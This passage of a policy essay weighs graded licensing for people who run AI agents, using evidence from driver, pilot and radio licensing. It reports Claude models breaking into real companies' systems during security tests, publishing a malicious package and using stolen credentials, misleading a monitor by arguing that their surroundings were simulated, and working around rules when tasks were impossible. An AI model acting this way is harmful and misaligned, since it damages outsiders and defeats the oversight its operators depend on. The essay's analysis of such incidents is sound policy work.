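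Existing proposals only partly cover a person who runs her own agent. DLA Piper describes the providers in Warner's draft as entities that "operate or offer" agents, which might include her. If so, she would have to register with the FTC before her agent could act for her on a large platform, and keep records as a company would. If she builds an agent to manage her own savings, the FCA's rules probably would not apply, because she is not in business and British financial law mainly regulates activities that people carry on as a business.

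She could not proceed under British car law, because a car can't be authorized for self-driving unless a company takes responsibility for it. Using a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offense. Applying the same rule to agents would effectively ban self-built ones, including those that endanger no one else.

Radio regulation offers a less drastic answer. Citizens Band users need no license but must use certified radios, while amateurs may build uncertified transmitters but must pass an exam and get a license. A similar rule for agents would let customers use an approved service with firm limits without a license, but require one for people who assemble their own agents and give them access to the outside world.

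A license could achieve less than the comparison with amateur radio suggests. An amateur can measure a homemade transmitter's power and frequency, and the exam covers how to keep both within the rules. Nobody can measure an open model's behavior with the same confidence, and the user may know less about it than a provider knows about its own model. The user can still choose a model with a good record, restrict its access and watch what it does.

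The rule would also favor large companies. Someone who runs an open model to keep her email private would need a license, while a customer of OpenAI or Meta would not, and some people would switch to avoid the exam. The government could reduce this effect by letting a licensed company oversee a self-built agent, much as the Automated Vehicles Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee a car with nobody in charge. The owner could keep her own model without getting a license, but she would have to let the company see enough of the agent's activity to know when to stop it.

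## Where to set the threshold and how to stage permissions

To license only the users whose agents can seriously harm other people, lawmakers would have to define which agents those are. They would also have to decide how much a new license holder may do right away. Regulators of driving, flying and amateur radio rarely give beginners every permission on the first day.

Under graduated licensing, the state lifts limits on a driver in stages as she gains experience. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and every US state now has a version. An American teenager typically starts with a learner's permit, which lets her drive only with an experienced adult in the car. An intermediate license then lets her drive alone, but not late at night or with several young passengers. IIHS, a research institute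 funded by US car insurers, describes current best practice as at least 70 hours of supervised practice, no intermediate license before 17, and a ban on intermediate drivers driving after 8 p.m. or carrying any teenage passengers.

The FAA stages pilots' permissions by whom they may carry and what they may fly. A student can fly alone once an instructor signs her off, but can't take passengers. A private pilot can take passengers but generally can't charge them. To command a jet, or any airplane weighing more than 12,500 pounds at takeoff, a pilot must pass a flight test for that type and earn a type rating. Some permissions also lapse with disuse. A pilot who has not made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days may not carry passengers until she has.

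Amateur-radio license classes limit how far a beginner's signal can travel. In the United States, the entry-level Technician license covers all amateur frequencies above 30 megahertz, where signals mostly travel short distances. It covers only small parts of the shortwave bands, where signals can reach other continents, and allows at most 200 watts there. The General and Amateur Extra classes open up the rest. Britain's power limits rise more steeply, from 25 watts for a Foundation license to 100 for an Intermediate and 1,000 for a Full one. American amateurs move up by exam alone and can take all three exams in one day, so they need no experience to reach the highest class.

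### What staged licensing did to crashes

Graduated driver licensing has by far the best evidence of any of these systems. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022) reviewed that evidence in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They conclude that graduated licensing reduces crashes among young drivers, though by varying amounts, and that stricter programs seem to prevent more deaths. Across five studies of injury crashes, they report a median fall of 21 percent, with individual results ranging from 2 to 46 percent.

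*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* notes that the 2011 edition of the review covered 34 studies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All were observational and none assigned states to graduated licensing at random, so safer cars or higher fuel prices could account for part of the fall.

Most of this research looked at the youngest drivers. In a 2011 study, Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall examined what happened once the limits ended. Using quarterly data on fatal crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19 in every state from 1986 to 2007, they compared quarters in which a state limited both night driving and passengers with quarters in which it had no graduated licensing. The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011) reprints their abstract.

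With the stricter programs, the rate of fatal crashes was 26 percent lower among 16-year-olds but 12 percent higher among 18-year-olds. Across all four ages, it was 3 percent lower, with a plausible range of 8 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so the study could not show an overall benefit. KBIA's *Fatal car crashes drop for 16-year-olds, rise for older teens* reports a total of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at age 16 and 1,086 more at 18.

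These rates count crashes per teenager, whether or not the teenager drives. Some of the fall at 16 must therefore come from 16-year-olds who were not yet driving alone, and some of the risk may only have moved to later ages. The study also covered only fatal crashes. Foss said in the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011) that the stricter programs saved many more 16-year-olds without a comparably large increase in fatal crashes at 18, and the researchers did not conclude that the programs fail.

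The rise at 18 has several possible explanations. In most states the staged rules end at 18, so a teenager can skip them by waiting. Masten told CBS News that teenagers had an incentive to do so (*Graduated driver license laws don't protect older teens*). Those who go through the stages may also get too little practice driving at night or with friends in the car before the restrictions on both are lifted. The rise could also be due to chance, because the plausible range for 18-year-olds starts at an increase of 1 percent.

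One survey found little evidence that teenagers put off getting a license to avoid the special rules for young drivers. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2014) reports that 54 percent of the 1,039 people surveyed had a license before they turned 18. The others mostly had no car, could get around without one, or found driving too expensive. Fewer than one in four said the rules were an important reason, and those who did were no quicker to get a license after 18. Income mattered far more. In households earning under $20,000, 25 percent had a license before 18, compared with 79 percent in households earning $100,000 or more.

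Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 applicants in Ohio. The state required applicants under 18 to complete driver education, 50 hours of practice and six months with a permit, but older applicants could skip all three. In their first year, drivers licensed at 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers, compared with 130 for those licensed at 16. The rate was still 19 percent lower for those licensed at 16 after adjustment for neighborhood income and for how applicants had done as learners. The researchers could not separate the effect of the training from that of the limits on night driving for younger drivers.

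Ohio's figures explain why 18 is a dangerous age to start driving, but not fully why deaths at 18 rose, since many teenagers delayed getting their licenses before graduated licensing existed. The figures do show that a staged scheme doesn't protect people who can get a license without going through the stages. Ohio has since extended driver education to everyone under 21. Queensland applies its stages to new drivers under 25. Its rules include 100 hours of supervised driving and a ban on high-powered cars, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018).

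Great Britain places fewer restrictions on new drivers. A learner needs a supervisor in the car, but after passing the test she can drive at any hour with any passengers. If she gets six penalty points within two years of passing, she loses her license and must retake the theory and practical tests. The UK government's *Novice driver research findings* concludes that graduated licensing has reduced collisions wherever governments have introduced it. In January 2026 ministers nevertheless proposed only a minimum learning period of three or six months. Northern Ireland scheduled a fuller scheme for October 2026, with limits on young passengers at night.

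The EU adopted a directive in 2025 that requires a probationary period of at least two years for new drivers, with stricter rules or penalties for offenses such as drunk driving. Member states have until late 2029 to apply it. Some already have a similar rule, including Germany, where new drivers may not drink any alcohol before driving.

Probation lets a beginner do everything a full license allows but makes the license easier to take away. That could suit agents, because nobody yet knows which limits would prevent the most harm. But probation works only if someone notices the violations. Police can stop a speeding car, but a person who receives a misleading email from an agent may never find out who sent it.

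### What should trigger the requirement

Age is a poor threshold for agents because nothing suggests that a 40-year-old beginner is safer than an 18-year-old one. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on what the agent does.

The number of steps an agent takes without approval is closest to what people mean by high autonomy, but it makes a poor threshold because steps differ so much in their effects. An agent can read a hundred files without affecting anyone, or send a thousand emails with one command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. An instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, so a threshold of ten steps would catch ordinary use. It would also burden the wrong people, because experts' instructions typically set off about 12 actions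 and novices' about five.

The time an agent works unattended is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code usually worked for about 45 seconds before it finished or stopped for its user, and that in early January only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Personal agents that run in the cloud are meant to work much longer. A time limit would also loosen as models get faster, because an agent could do more in an hour.

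A spending limit is simple, and a card company could enforce it, but it might not prevent harms like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, which cost its operator almost nothing. The number of agents running at once matters for supervision and crowding, but it is hard to count. One provider can't see what a user runs with another, and an agent that starts five helpers could count as one or six.

The best guide to the danger an agent poses to other people is what it can access and what it may do there. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If that is roughly right, a threshold based on actions that outsiders can't undo would not affect most agent work. The estimate has weaknesses, however, because Claude classified the actions and almost half of them were in software engineering,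 where people can usually reverse a mistake. A personal agent that spends its day writing to landlords would take irreversible actions far more often.

Access is also hard to define. An agent using a browser logged in to someone's accounts can do nearly everything the owner can do with them, so a rule that only listed accounts would not distinguish reading mail from answering it. The threshold should therefore be based on the kind of action: contacting large numbers of strangers, publishing, or changing systems that belong to someone else. Limits on spending, time and numbers can then apply within each stage.

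### What the user still does

Another way to grade agents is by how much they leave to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. They use the example of someone who wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

- **Operator:** she plans and does the research, and the agent helps when she asks.
- **Collaborator:** they divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
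- **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks for her advice along the way.
- **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants her to sign off on something consequential.
- **Observer:** she can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but nothing else.

A developer can build the same agent for any of these roles, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy, but it can't hurt anyone if a calculator is its only tool. A licensing threshold based on autonomy levels therefore also needs some measure of the agent's access.

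Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. This would be product approval, since users would need no permission. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model and set of tools in a particular setting. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Testers could first have the agent attempt tasks alone, then add a little more human help each round until it succeeded. The least help it needed would indicate its level.

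The certificate might also be based on the agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the software around a model for its impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. This would take little effort and could work for agents that people assemble themselves. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check, but point out that code does not show how a user and an agent will interact.

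At the approver level, risk depends heavily on how the user and the agent interact. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only a single click of approval from its user to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn money on its own. A rule that exempted every agent with an approval button would then exempt many agents that nobody was supervising.

There is now good evidence that people do approve requests carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50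 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for a change it wanted to make, from approval by users to automated checks. But even if real users caught two or three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve most of them. A licensing rule that counts human approvals as supervision would therefore measure how often people click "approve", which doesn't show that they noticed the danger.

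### Whether experience shows readiness

Graduated licensing relies on beginners improving with practice, as drivers do. *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of driving lessons given by parents, cites research in which teenagers' crashes fell by 40 percent after 18 months of driving.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in. It argues that regulators should ask whether the user is in a position to intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

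That interpretation is plausible, but the numbers also fit a less reassuring one. Users who stop approving actions have to interrupt if they want to change anything, and experienced users may take on harder tasks in which more goes wrong. The figures don't show whether users interrupted in time. Anthropic also cautions that programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, which people can't do with an email.

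Knowing the task seems to matter as well as knowing the tool. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better. The rating applied to one task at a time, so an experienced engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Similarly, six months of booking travel with an agent would be little evidence of whether someone should let it maintain software.

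These studies all measure what users do or whether they get what they want, but none measures harm to other people, which licensing is meant to prevent. Until there is evidence about harm, time spent with an agent is a reason to let a user apply for the next stage, but it should not be enough to admit her.

### A three-stage scheme

The scheme below combines the approach used for Citizens Band radio, where anyone may use an approved device within its limits, with the graded permissions given to amateur radio operators and drivers. The numbers are illustrative because there are no accident records to calculate them from.

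| | Open use | Restricted license | Full license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone, without applying | Registered users who pass a test | Users with six months of restricted use who pass a harder test |
| Strangers the agent may contact | 10 a day | 100 a day | No general limit |
| Spending without approval | $100 a day | $1,000 a day | Up to the user's insurance cover |
| Publishing | Drafts only, which the user posts herself | On sites that accept agents | On sites that accept agents |
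| Other people's systems | No changes | Proposed changes, if the owner accepts them from agents | Direct changes, if the owner agrees in writing |
| Time until the agent stops unless the user checks its log | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| Agents at once | 3 | 10 | As many as she can stop with one command |

Open use would cover looking for an apartment, selling a keyboard or disputing a bill. Providers would have to build the limits on open use into the product so that users couldn't remove them. MJ Rathbun's operator would have needed a restricted license to offer code to strangers, and the agent could have published its attack on Shambaugh only on a site that accepted agents.

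The scheme mostly avoids approvals of single actions. Where it depends on the user's judgment, the agent could ask her to approve a written plan before a long task. Anthropic found that users turn down 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People appear to read the plans, though they may turn down more of them simply because plans contain more that they want to change.

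Users could get around every stage. The easiest way to exceed the limits on open use is to sign up with several providers. Five accounts would raise the limits to 50 strangers and $500 a day, and a user could add more accounts in relatives' names. Only a shared record of users would reveal this, and it would require registering people the scheme otherwise leaves alone. If the limits are low enough, lawmakers might do better to accept some cheating.

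A restricted user could borrow someone else's full license. She could also build her six-month clean record by leaving an agent idle. Requiring a minimum amount of activity would help a little, but she could meet the requirement by having the agent send harmless messages to a friend. Even a clean record earned honestly proves less than a driver's does, because the people an agent misleads often can't tell whom to report.

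Someone who wanted full permissions without taking the tests could download an open model and run it herself, with no provider to check for a license. She could also register a company and call the agent a business tool. That is like waiting until 18 to get a driver's license in order to avoid the staged restrictions. The stages for agents should likewise cover every new user of a powerful agent, including employees, not just people who use a consumer app.

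A person with a full license could also evade the licensing rules by running agents for paying customers who have no license. The rules would then have to treat that person as a provider, just as aviation rules require more of pilots who start charging passengers.

When lawmakers evaluate this scheme, they should also look beyond restricted users, as Masten and colleagues did when they tested graduated licensing. If lawmakers counted incidents only among restricted users, they might find few and miss a rise among people who had just received full licenses.

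### Whether a new model needs a new rating

An airline pilot with a type rating can fly later versions of the same type after training on the differences. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could fly it without a new rating, after a short computer course. The course didn't cover new software that could push the nose down by itself. In 2018 and 2019 the software acted on false readings from a sensor, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA later required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

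AI models differ from one another at least as much as airplanes do. In the exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But a type rating works because an instructor can teach the pilot how an airplane differs from others. Nobody could have taught users how Mythos 5 would behave before testers discovered it, and providers now release models so often that users would constantly have to retake exams.

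Under the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, the developer would do this work. A change to the model, its tools or its setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply, with a faster review for minor updates. This is the better rule for most new models, because the developer can test the model once for everyone who uses it.

A user needs new training when her job changes, and that can happen without a new model. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its personal and team plans. A user who had been approving each action, and who accepted the new default, moved most of the way from approver to observer. A rating tied to her role, unlike one tied to the model's name, would have required her to learn how to watch an agent without approving each action.

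People who assemble their own agents have no developer to handle this. An aviation-style rule would have required MJ Rathbun's operator to hold a rating for each model he used. A restricted license could limit such users to certified models. Full license holders could use any model if they first ran it on an isolated machine with copies of their real tasks and kept the log.

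## What a test of competence or fitness should measure

An exam for agent users is worth requiring only if the people who pass it do less harm to others than the people it keeps out would have done. Regulators rarely know whether their own exams meet this standard. Someone who fails a driving test isn't allowed to drive alone, so nobody can count the crashes she would have had. But regulators sometimes change what applicants must study or prove, and researchers can then check whether accidents change too.

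### Driver education

Many US states let teenagers get a license earlier if they have taken a driving course. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) describes the largest attempt to find out whether such courses make safer drivers. In the late 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) listed more than 1,700 things that drivers do and had safety experts rate the importance of each. The agency built a course of over 70 hours around the important ones, with time in a simulator, on a closed track and on the road at night. A second course took about 20 hours, only one of them on the road, and covered little more than students needed to pass the licensing test.

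Researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, then randomly assigned 16,338 students to the long course, the short course or no course. Earlier studies had mostly compared students who chose driver education with students who didn't, and the volunteers may have been more cautious. Random assignment removes that problem. The trial cost more than $4 million and was large enough to detect a difference of about 15 percent in crash rates.

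Several teams analyzed the results, and those that counted every student assigned to a group found that the long course either made no difference or made things worse. Students who took a course got their licenses sooner, which gave them more time on the road and so more chances to crash.

The original report by Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983), *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, was more favorable. It found that students from both courses had fewer accidents and violations in their first six months of licensed driving than licensed students who took no course. Williams and colleagues reject this comparison because it leaves out students who were not yet licensed, so the groups were no longer random. The licensed students who took no course also reported driving more. And the 20-hour course did as well as the 70-hour one,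 which is hard to explain if the training caused the improvement.

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, a Cochrane review by Roberts and Kwan (2001), covers the DeKalb trial and a smaller one in New Zealand. In DeKalb, 27.5 percent of students with driver education had at least one crash as a driver, compared with 26.7 percent of those without. In New Zealand the figures were 16 and 14.5 percent. Both differences could be due to chance. The plausible range for DeKalb runs from a 2 percent lower risk to a 9 percent higher one, so any benefit is likely to be small. Courses for people who already have a license do no better. In *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, Ker, Roberts and colleagues had data on close to 300,000 participants for some outcomes and could rule out even modest benefits.

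Williams and colleagues describe an Australian trial that is the most relevant to a written exam. It randomly assigned about 800 young men to different kinds of training or to none. The trained men scored higher on tests of traffic law and safety, but they crashed as often as the untrained men.

One exception is a compulsory program that Denmark introduced in 1986, which combined classroom lessons with progressively harder driving. Crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers it affected and by 17 percent among older drivers it did not affect. This was not a randomized trial, but the difference is large.

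In 1993 Louisiana began to require a 26-hour course for anyone who wanted a license at 15, while 16-year-olds needed only six hours. Crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, but crashes per *licensed* 15-year-old went up. The course cost several hundred dollars, and about a third fewer 15-year-olds got licenses. The requirement reduced harm by keeping 15-year-olds off the road, and there is no sign that it made those who took the course better drivers. Before crediting an exam for AI agents with a fall in incidents, a government would have to check that the exam had not merely discouraged people from using agents.

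This evidence counts against a license that consists mainly of a course, as the proposed AI Driver's Licence does. If 70 hours with handpicked instructors did not reduce crashes, five to twelve hours of online study is unlikely to make people much safer with agents. A course might even increase harm if people who complete it feel ready to give an agent access they would otherwise withhold. The evidence does not show that the driving test is useless, because students in every DeKalb group had to pass it before they could drive alone.

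### The Morse code requirement

A test can also remain in use long after it has stopped measuring the right thing. When Congress first required radio licenses in 1912, stations mostly communicated in Morse code. An amateur who couldn't read Morse couldn't recognize a distress call or understand a naval operator telling him to get off the air, so the skill directly affected the risk he posed to others.

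Voice and digital transmission later removed most of that connection, but international rules kept the test in place. According to the *05-235 Report and Order*, an FCC decision reproduced by ARRL, the US association of radio amateurs, countries had to test Morse until July 2003 except for people who used only frequencies above 30 megahertz. The Federal Register (2000) records that the FCC cut its three Morse tests to one, at five words per minute, and said the international rules allowed no further reduction.

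From 2003 each country could decide for itself whether to require a Morse test, but the FCC took more than three years to act. The FCC's *Amateur Service Rules* (2007) abolished the last Morse test from February 23, 2007, after more than 3,800 comments. The agency called the requirement "now unnecessary" and thought it might discourage amateurs from improving their other skills. Radio World's *FCC Backs Decision to Drop Morse Requirements for Amateur Operator Licenses* gives two further reasons: knowing Morse is little indication of what someone can contribute to amateur radio, and emergency messages now travel by faster means. Two people asked the FCC to reconsider, one of them arguing that amateurs who knew Morse could act as a strategic reserve, but the FCC refused.

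An obsolete test does harm that is easy to overlook. The people it excludes cause no interference and appear in no accident reports, so nothing prompts officials to ask whether they would have been safe. The harm from removing a test is much easier to imagine, since any later accident could be blamed on its removal.

### Medical exams for pilots

The United States relaxed a test of fitness for private pilots in 2017. Until then, most of them needed a third-class medical certificate, which only an FAA-designated doctor can issue. Under the alternative, BasicMed, a pilot can go to any licensed physician. The pilot must also complete an online medical course every other year, according to *FAA report validates BasicMed safety* by AOPA, a pilots' association that lobbied for the change. BasicMed pilots originally could not fly for pay, above 18,000 feet, faster than 250 knots, or in aircraft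 that had more than six seats or weighed over 6,000 pounds.

In *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, Mills and Greenhaw (2021) compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 pilots who held third-class certificates, for the FAA, from May 2017 to the end of 2019. The figure of 110,400 given for the second group in their summary is the number of medical exams, and some pilots had more than one.

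| | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Pilots whose last FAA exam required a special medical waiver | 28% | 10.5% |
| Median time from last FAA exam to accident | 2.9 years | 0.6 years |

The differences in accident rates are small enough that they could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, flight hours and other factors, Mills and Greenhaw put the odds of an accident 9 percent higher under BasicMed, with a plausible range from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher. The flight hours are estimates based on what pilots had reported at their FAA exams.

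Selection limits what the comparison can show. Mills and Greenhaw included BasicMed pilots only if they had passed an FAA exam since the end of April 2012, so anyone the exam had permanently turned away was missing from both groups. The study compares pilots the FAA had examined recently with pilots it had examined a few years earlier, and hardly tests what happens when pilots never take an exam. Pilots also chose whether to use BasicMed. Those with a medical condition had more reason to choose it, which would raise the group's risk, but BasicMed pilots also had about twice as many total flight hours, which might lower it.

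The BasicMed group does seem to have been less healthy. *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) found that BasicMed pilots were 53 percent more likely to die of medical causes, after adjusting for age and waivers. They were three times as likely to die of a condition that incapacitates suddenly.

That difference barely affected accidents, because few accidents have medical causes. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, counted 214 mishaps among BasicMed pilots that investigators had attributed to human or medical factors. Only two were medical, as were only 15 of 2,143 among third-class pilots. A medical exam that prevented all the medical mishaps would have reduced the total by less than 1 percent in either group.

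Medical accidents may be rare because earlier exams kept the sickest people out. Sport pilots offer a way to check, since they fly light aircraft without an FAA medical certificate. In *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, Norris and Skaggs (2023) studied 2,585 sport pilots, 2,086 of whom had never held a medical certificate. They matched them with the same number of private pilots who held third-class medical certificates and had received their licenses in the same month.

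The sport pilots had 113 accidents and the private pilots had 40. After adjusting for age, the sport pilots' risk was 1.8 times as high (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). But investigators listed a medical factor in only five of the sport pilots' accidents and two of the private pilots', so poor health explains little of the gap. Sport pilots who had once held a medical certificate also crashed nearly as often as those who never had (3.8 percent compared with 4.5 percent).

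The gap might come from training, since a sport license requires only 20 hours of flight time, or from the aircraft, which Norris and Skaggs did not examine. They also had no record of how much the pilots flew. The study is a reason to worry about lighter licensing as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the missing requirements mattered.

Congress expanded BasicMed without clearer evidence. In 2023 the FAA reported to Congress that BasicMed pilots were no more likely to have an accident, although Mills and Greenhaw had warned against reading their result as proof of no difference. In November 2024, on Congress's orders, the FAA (2024) raised the weight limit to 12,500 pounds and the passenger limit from five to six, although the report's data came from smaller aircraft.

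A test can prevent only the harm that comes from what it measures, so its designers should begin with a list of incidents and their causes. A medical exam for users of AI agents, for example, would make little sense, because an agent can stop and wait if its user falls ill.

### Skills an agent exam could cover

Users control a few of the things that seem to have mattered in the incidents so far. The table lists skills that an examiner could test by having candidates use an agent on an isolated system with invented people and accounts.

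| Skill | Task for the candidate | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Connect an agent to a mailbox so that it can sort messages | Leaving it able to send or delete them |
| Setting boundaries | Write instructions for a task that could affect outsiders | Leaving out whom the agent may contact or what it may change |
| Noticing trouble | Watch several runs, some of which go wrong | Missing the dangerous ones, or raising the alarm at nearly everything |
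| Stopping | Halt an agent that has started helpers and scheduled later work | Leaving any of it running |
| Undoing | Clean up after an agent has emailed strangers and shared a password | Not changing the password or not telling the people affected |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organizations that test its models without the usual safeguards against hacking. It tells them to phrase boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the statement is false, the model has no instruction to fall back on. Testers should also confirm before starting that a task is possible, because an agent that can't finish a task within the rules will often look for a way around them. An examiner could check for both precautions.

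Noticing trouble may be the hardest skill to test, because an agent's explanations can mislead its supervisor. When Anthropic tested new monitoring programs on past incidents, the ones that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the worst case. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the argument as sound. A human supervisor could make the same mistake, so a good exam would include a run in which the agent gives a calm, plausible account of something it should not be doing.

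Testing all of this would require a practical exam. The AI Driver's Licence would probably let applicants take a multiple-choice test online, and an applicant could have her agent answer the questions for her.

### A mistake made by experts

The incident that Anthropic's monitors missed was one of four in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Every test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

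Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Neither knew about the open connection. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found all four only by searching its records in July and August. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed the incidents either.

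In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

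A written exam would almost certainly not have caught the error, because the people who ran these tests knew that an isolated system should have no outside connection. They lacked a check before each run. A practical exam could tell a candidate that an agent is offline, leave the connection open, and see whether she tests it before she starts.

Testing whether someone follows the correct procedure would reward the right habit, but people are more careful in front of an examiner than on an ordinary working day. Someone could follow the procedure in her exam and for months afterwards, then skip it on a day when it matters. Serious failures by AI agents can also be rare. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500.

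Anthropic's remedies rely less on memory. It now wants testers to verify that the system is sealed before every evaluation. It also built a program that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A provider could build similar controls into a consumer product, but people who assemble their own agents would have to set up their own controls.

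Better-trained staff would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online, either. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real. When it rebuilt one of the scenarios in simulation, the rate of severely harmful actions again depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 took one about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

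### Finding out whether training works

Before making a course or exam compulsory, a government could test it as NHTSA tested driver education. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment on careless approvals, in which 13.6 percent of testers refused the dangerous command, but give half the testers a course first and compare the two groups' refusal rates. Detecting a rise from 13.6 to 20 percent would take just over a thousand testers in all, by the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5 percent significance level).

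A good result would show only that trained people refuse more dangerous commands in an experiment. The Australian men also did better on their tests. To learn whether training reduces harm, researchers would have to follow users afterwards, which takes far more people because serious incidents are rare. If 1 percent of users caused a serious incident in a year, a trial would need roughly 64,000 people in each group to detect a 15 percent reduction.

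That would be a huge trial for a university, but not for a provider with millions of customers. Meta or OpenAI could offer a course to a random sample of new users and compare complaints about their agents with complaints about everyone else's. They should count everyone offered the course, including those who never finished it, to avoid the error in the first DeKalb report. They should also count incidents per user as well as per task. If trained users make fewer mistakes on each task but give their agents twice as many tasks, other people may be no safer.

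### How soon the exam would be out of date

An exam about agents would go out of date much faster than one about radio. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgment. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself on realizing that its target was real. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic had revised both views. It concluded that the models had also shown poor judgment, and when it replayed the newest model's run from different points, the model usually continued attacking.

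The rules for amateur radio suggest how to limit the damage from an outdated test. The FCC wrote the required Morse speed into its regulation, so changing the speed took a formal rulemaking, and abolishing the Morse test also took a change in international rules. For the written exams, the regulation sets the number of questions and the passing score (26 out of 35 for a beginner) and requires the exams to show that the applicant is qualified to operate a station. It leaves the questions to volunteer examiners, who hold licenses and can replace a question without a change to FCC rules. A law on AI agents could likewise name the skills to be tested and let examiners choose the tasks.

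License holders would also need to keep their knowledge current. BasicMed's online course, required every two years, is an inexpensive precedent, but agents can change a lot in two years, and the DeKalb results give little reason to expect another course to help much. A short practical retest would be more informative, particularly when a user wants to give an agent a new kind of access.

General skills stay useful longer than knowledge of a product. "Give an agent no more access than it needs" will probably still be good advice in ten years, but it is easy to recite. Asking a candidate to find the right setting in this month's version of Dots is a better test of what she will do, but the answer may change with the next update. Examiners could partly keep the test from going out of date by having each candidate use the agent she intends to run. The tools would stay current, and the faults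 that examiners plant could remain much the same. Examiners would have to replace a fault once agents began to catch it on their own, because a candidate could then pass without noticing it.

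## Screening for dangerous applicants and the power to refuse them

A skill test can't show what an applicant intends to do with the skill. Someone who plans to shoot his neighbor may handle a gun safely, and someone who plans to defraud strangers through an AI agent may know how to limit its access. Officials who license guns therefore look mainly at an applicant's past and, in some countries, at his reasons and character. Sometimes they have to refuse someone who has no criminal record.

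### Applying for a gun in Connecticut and in Britain

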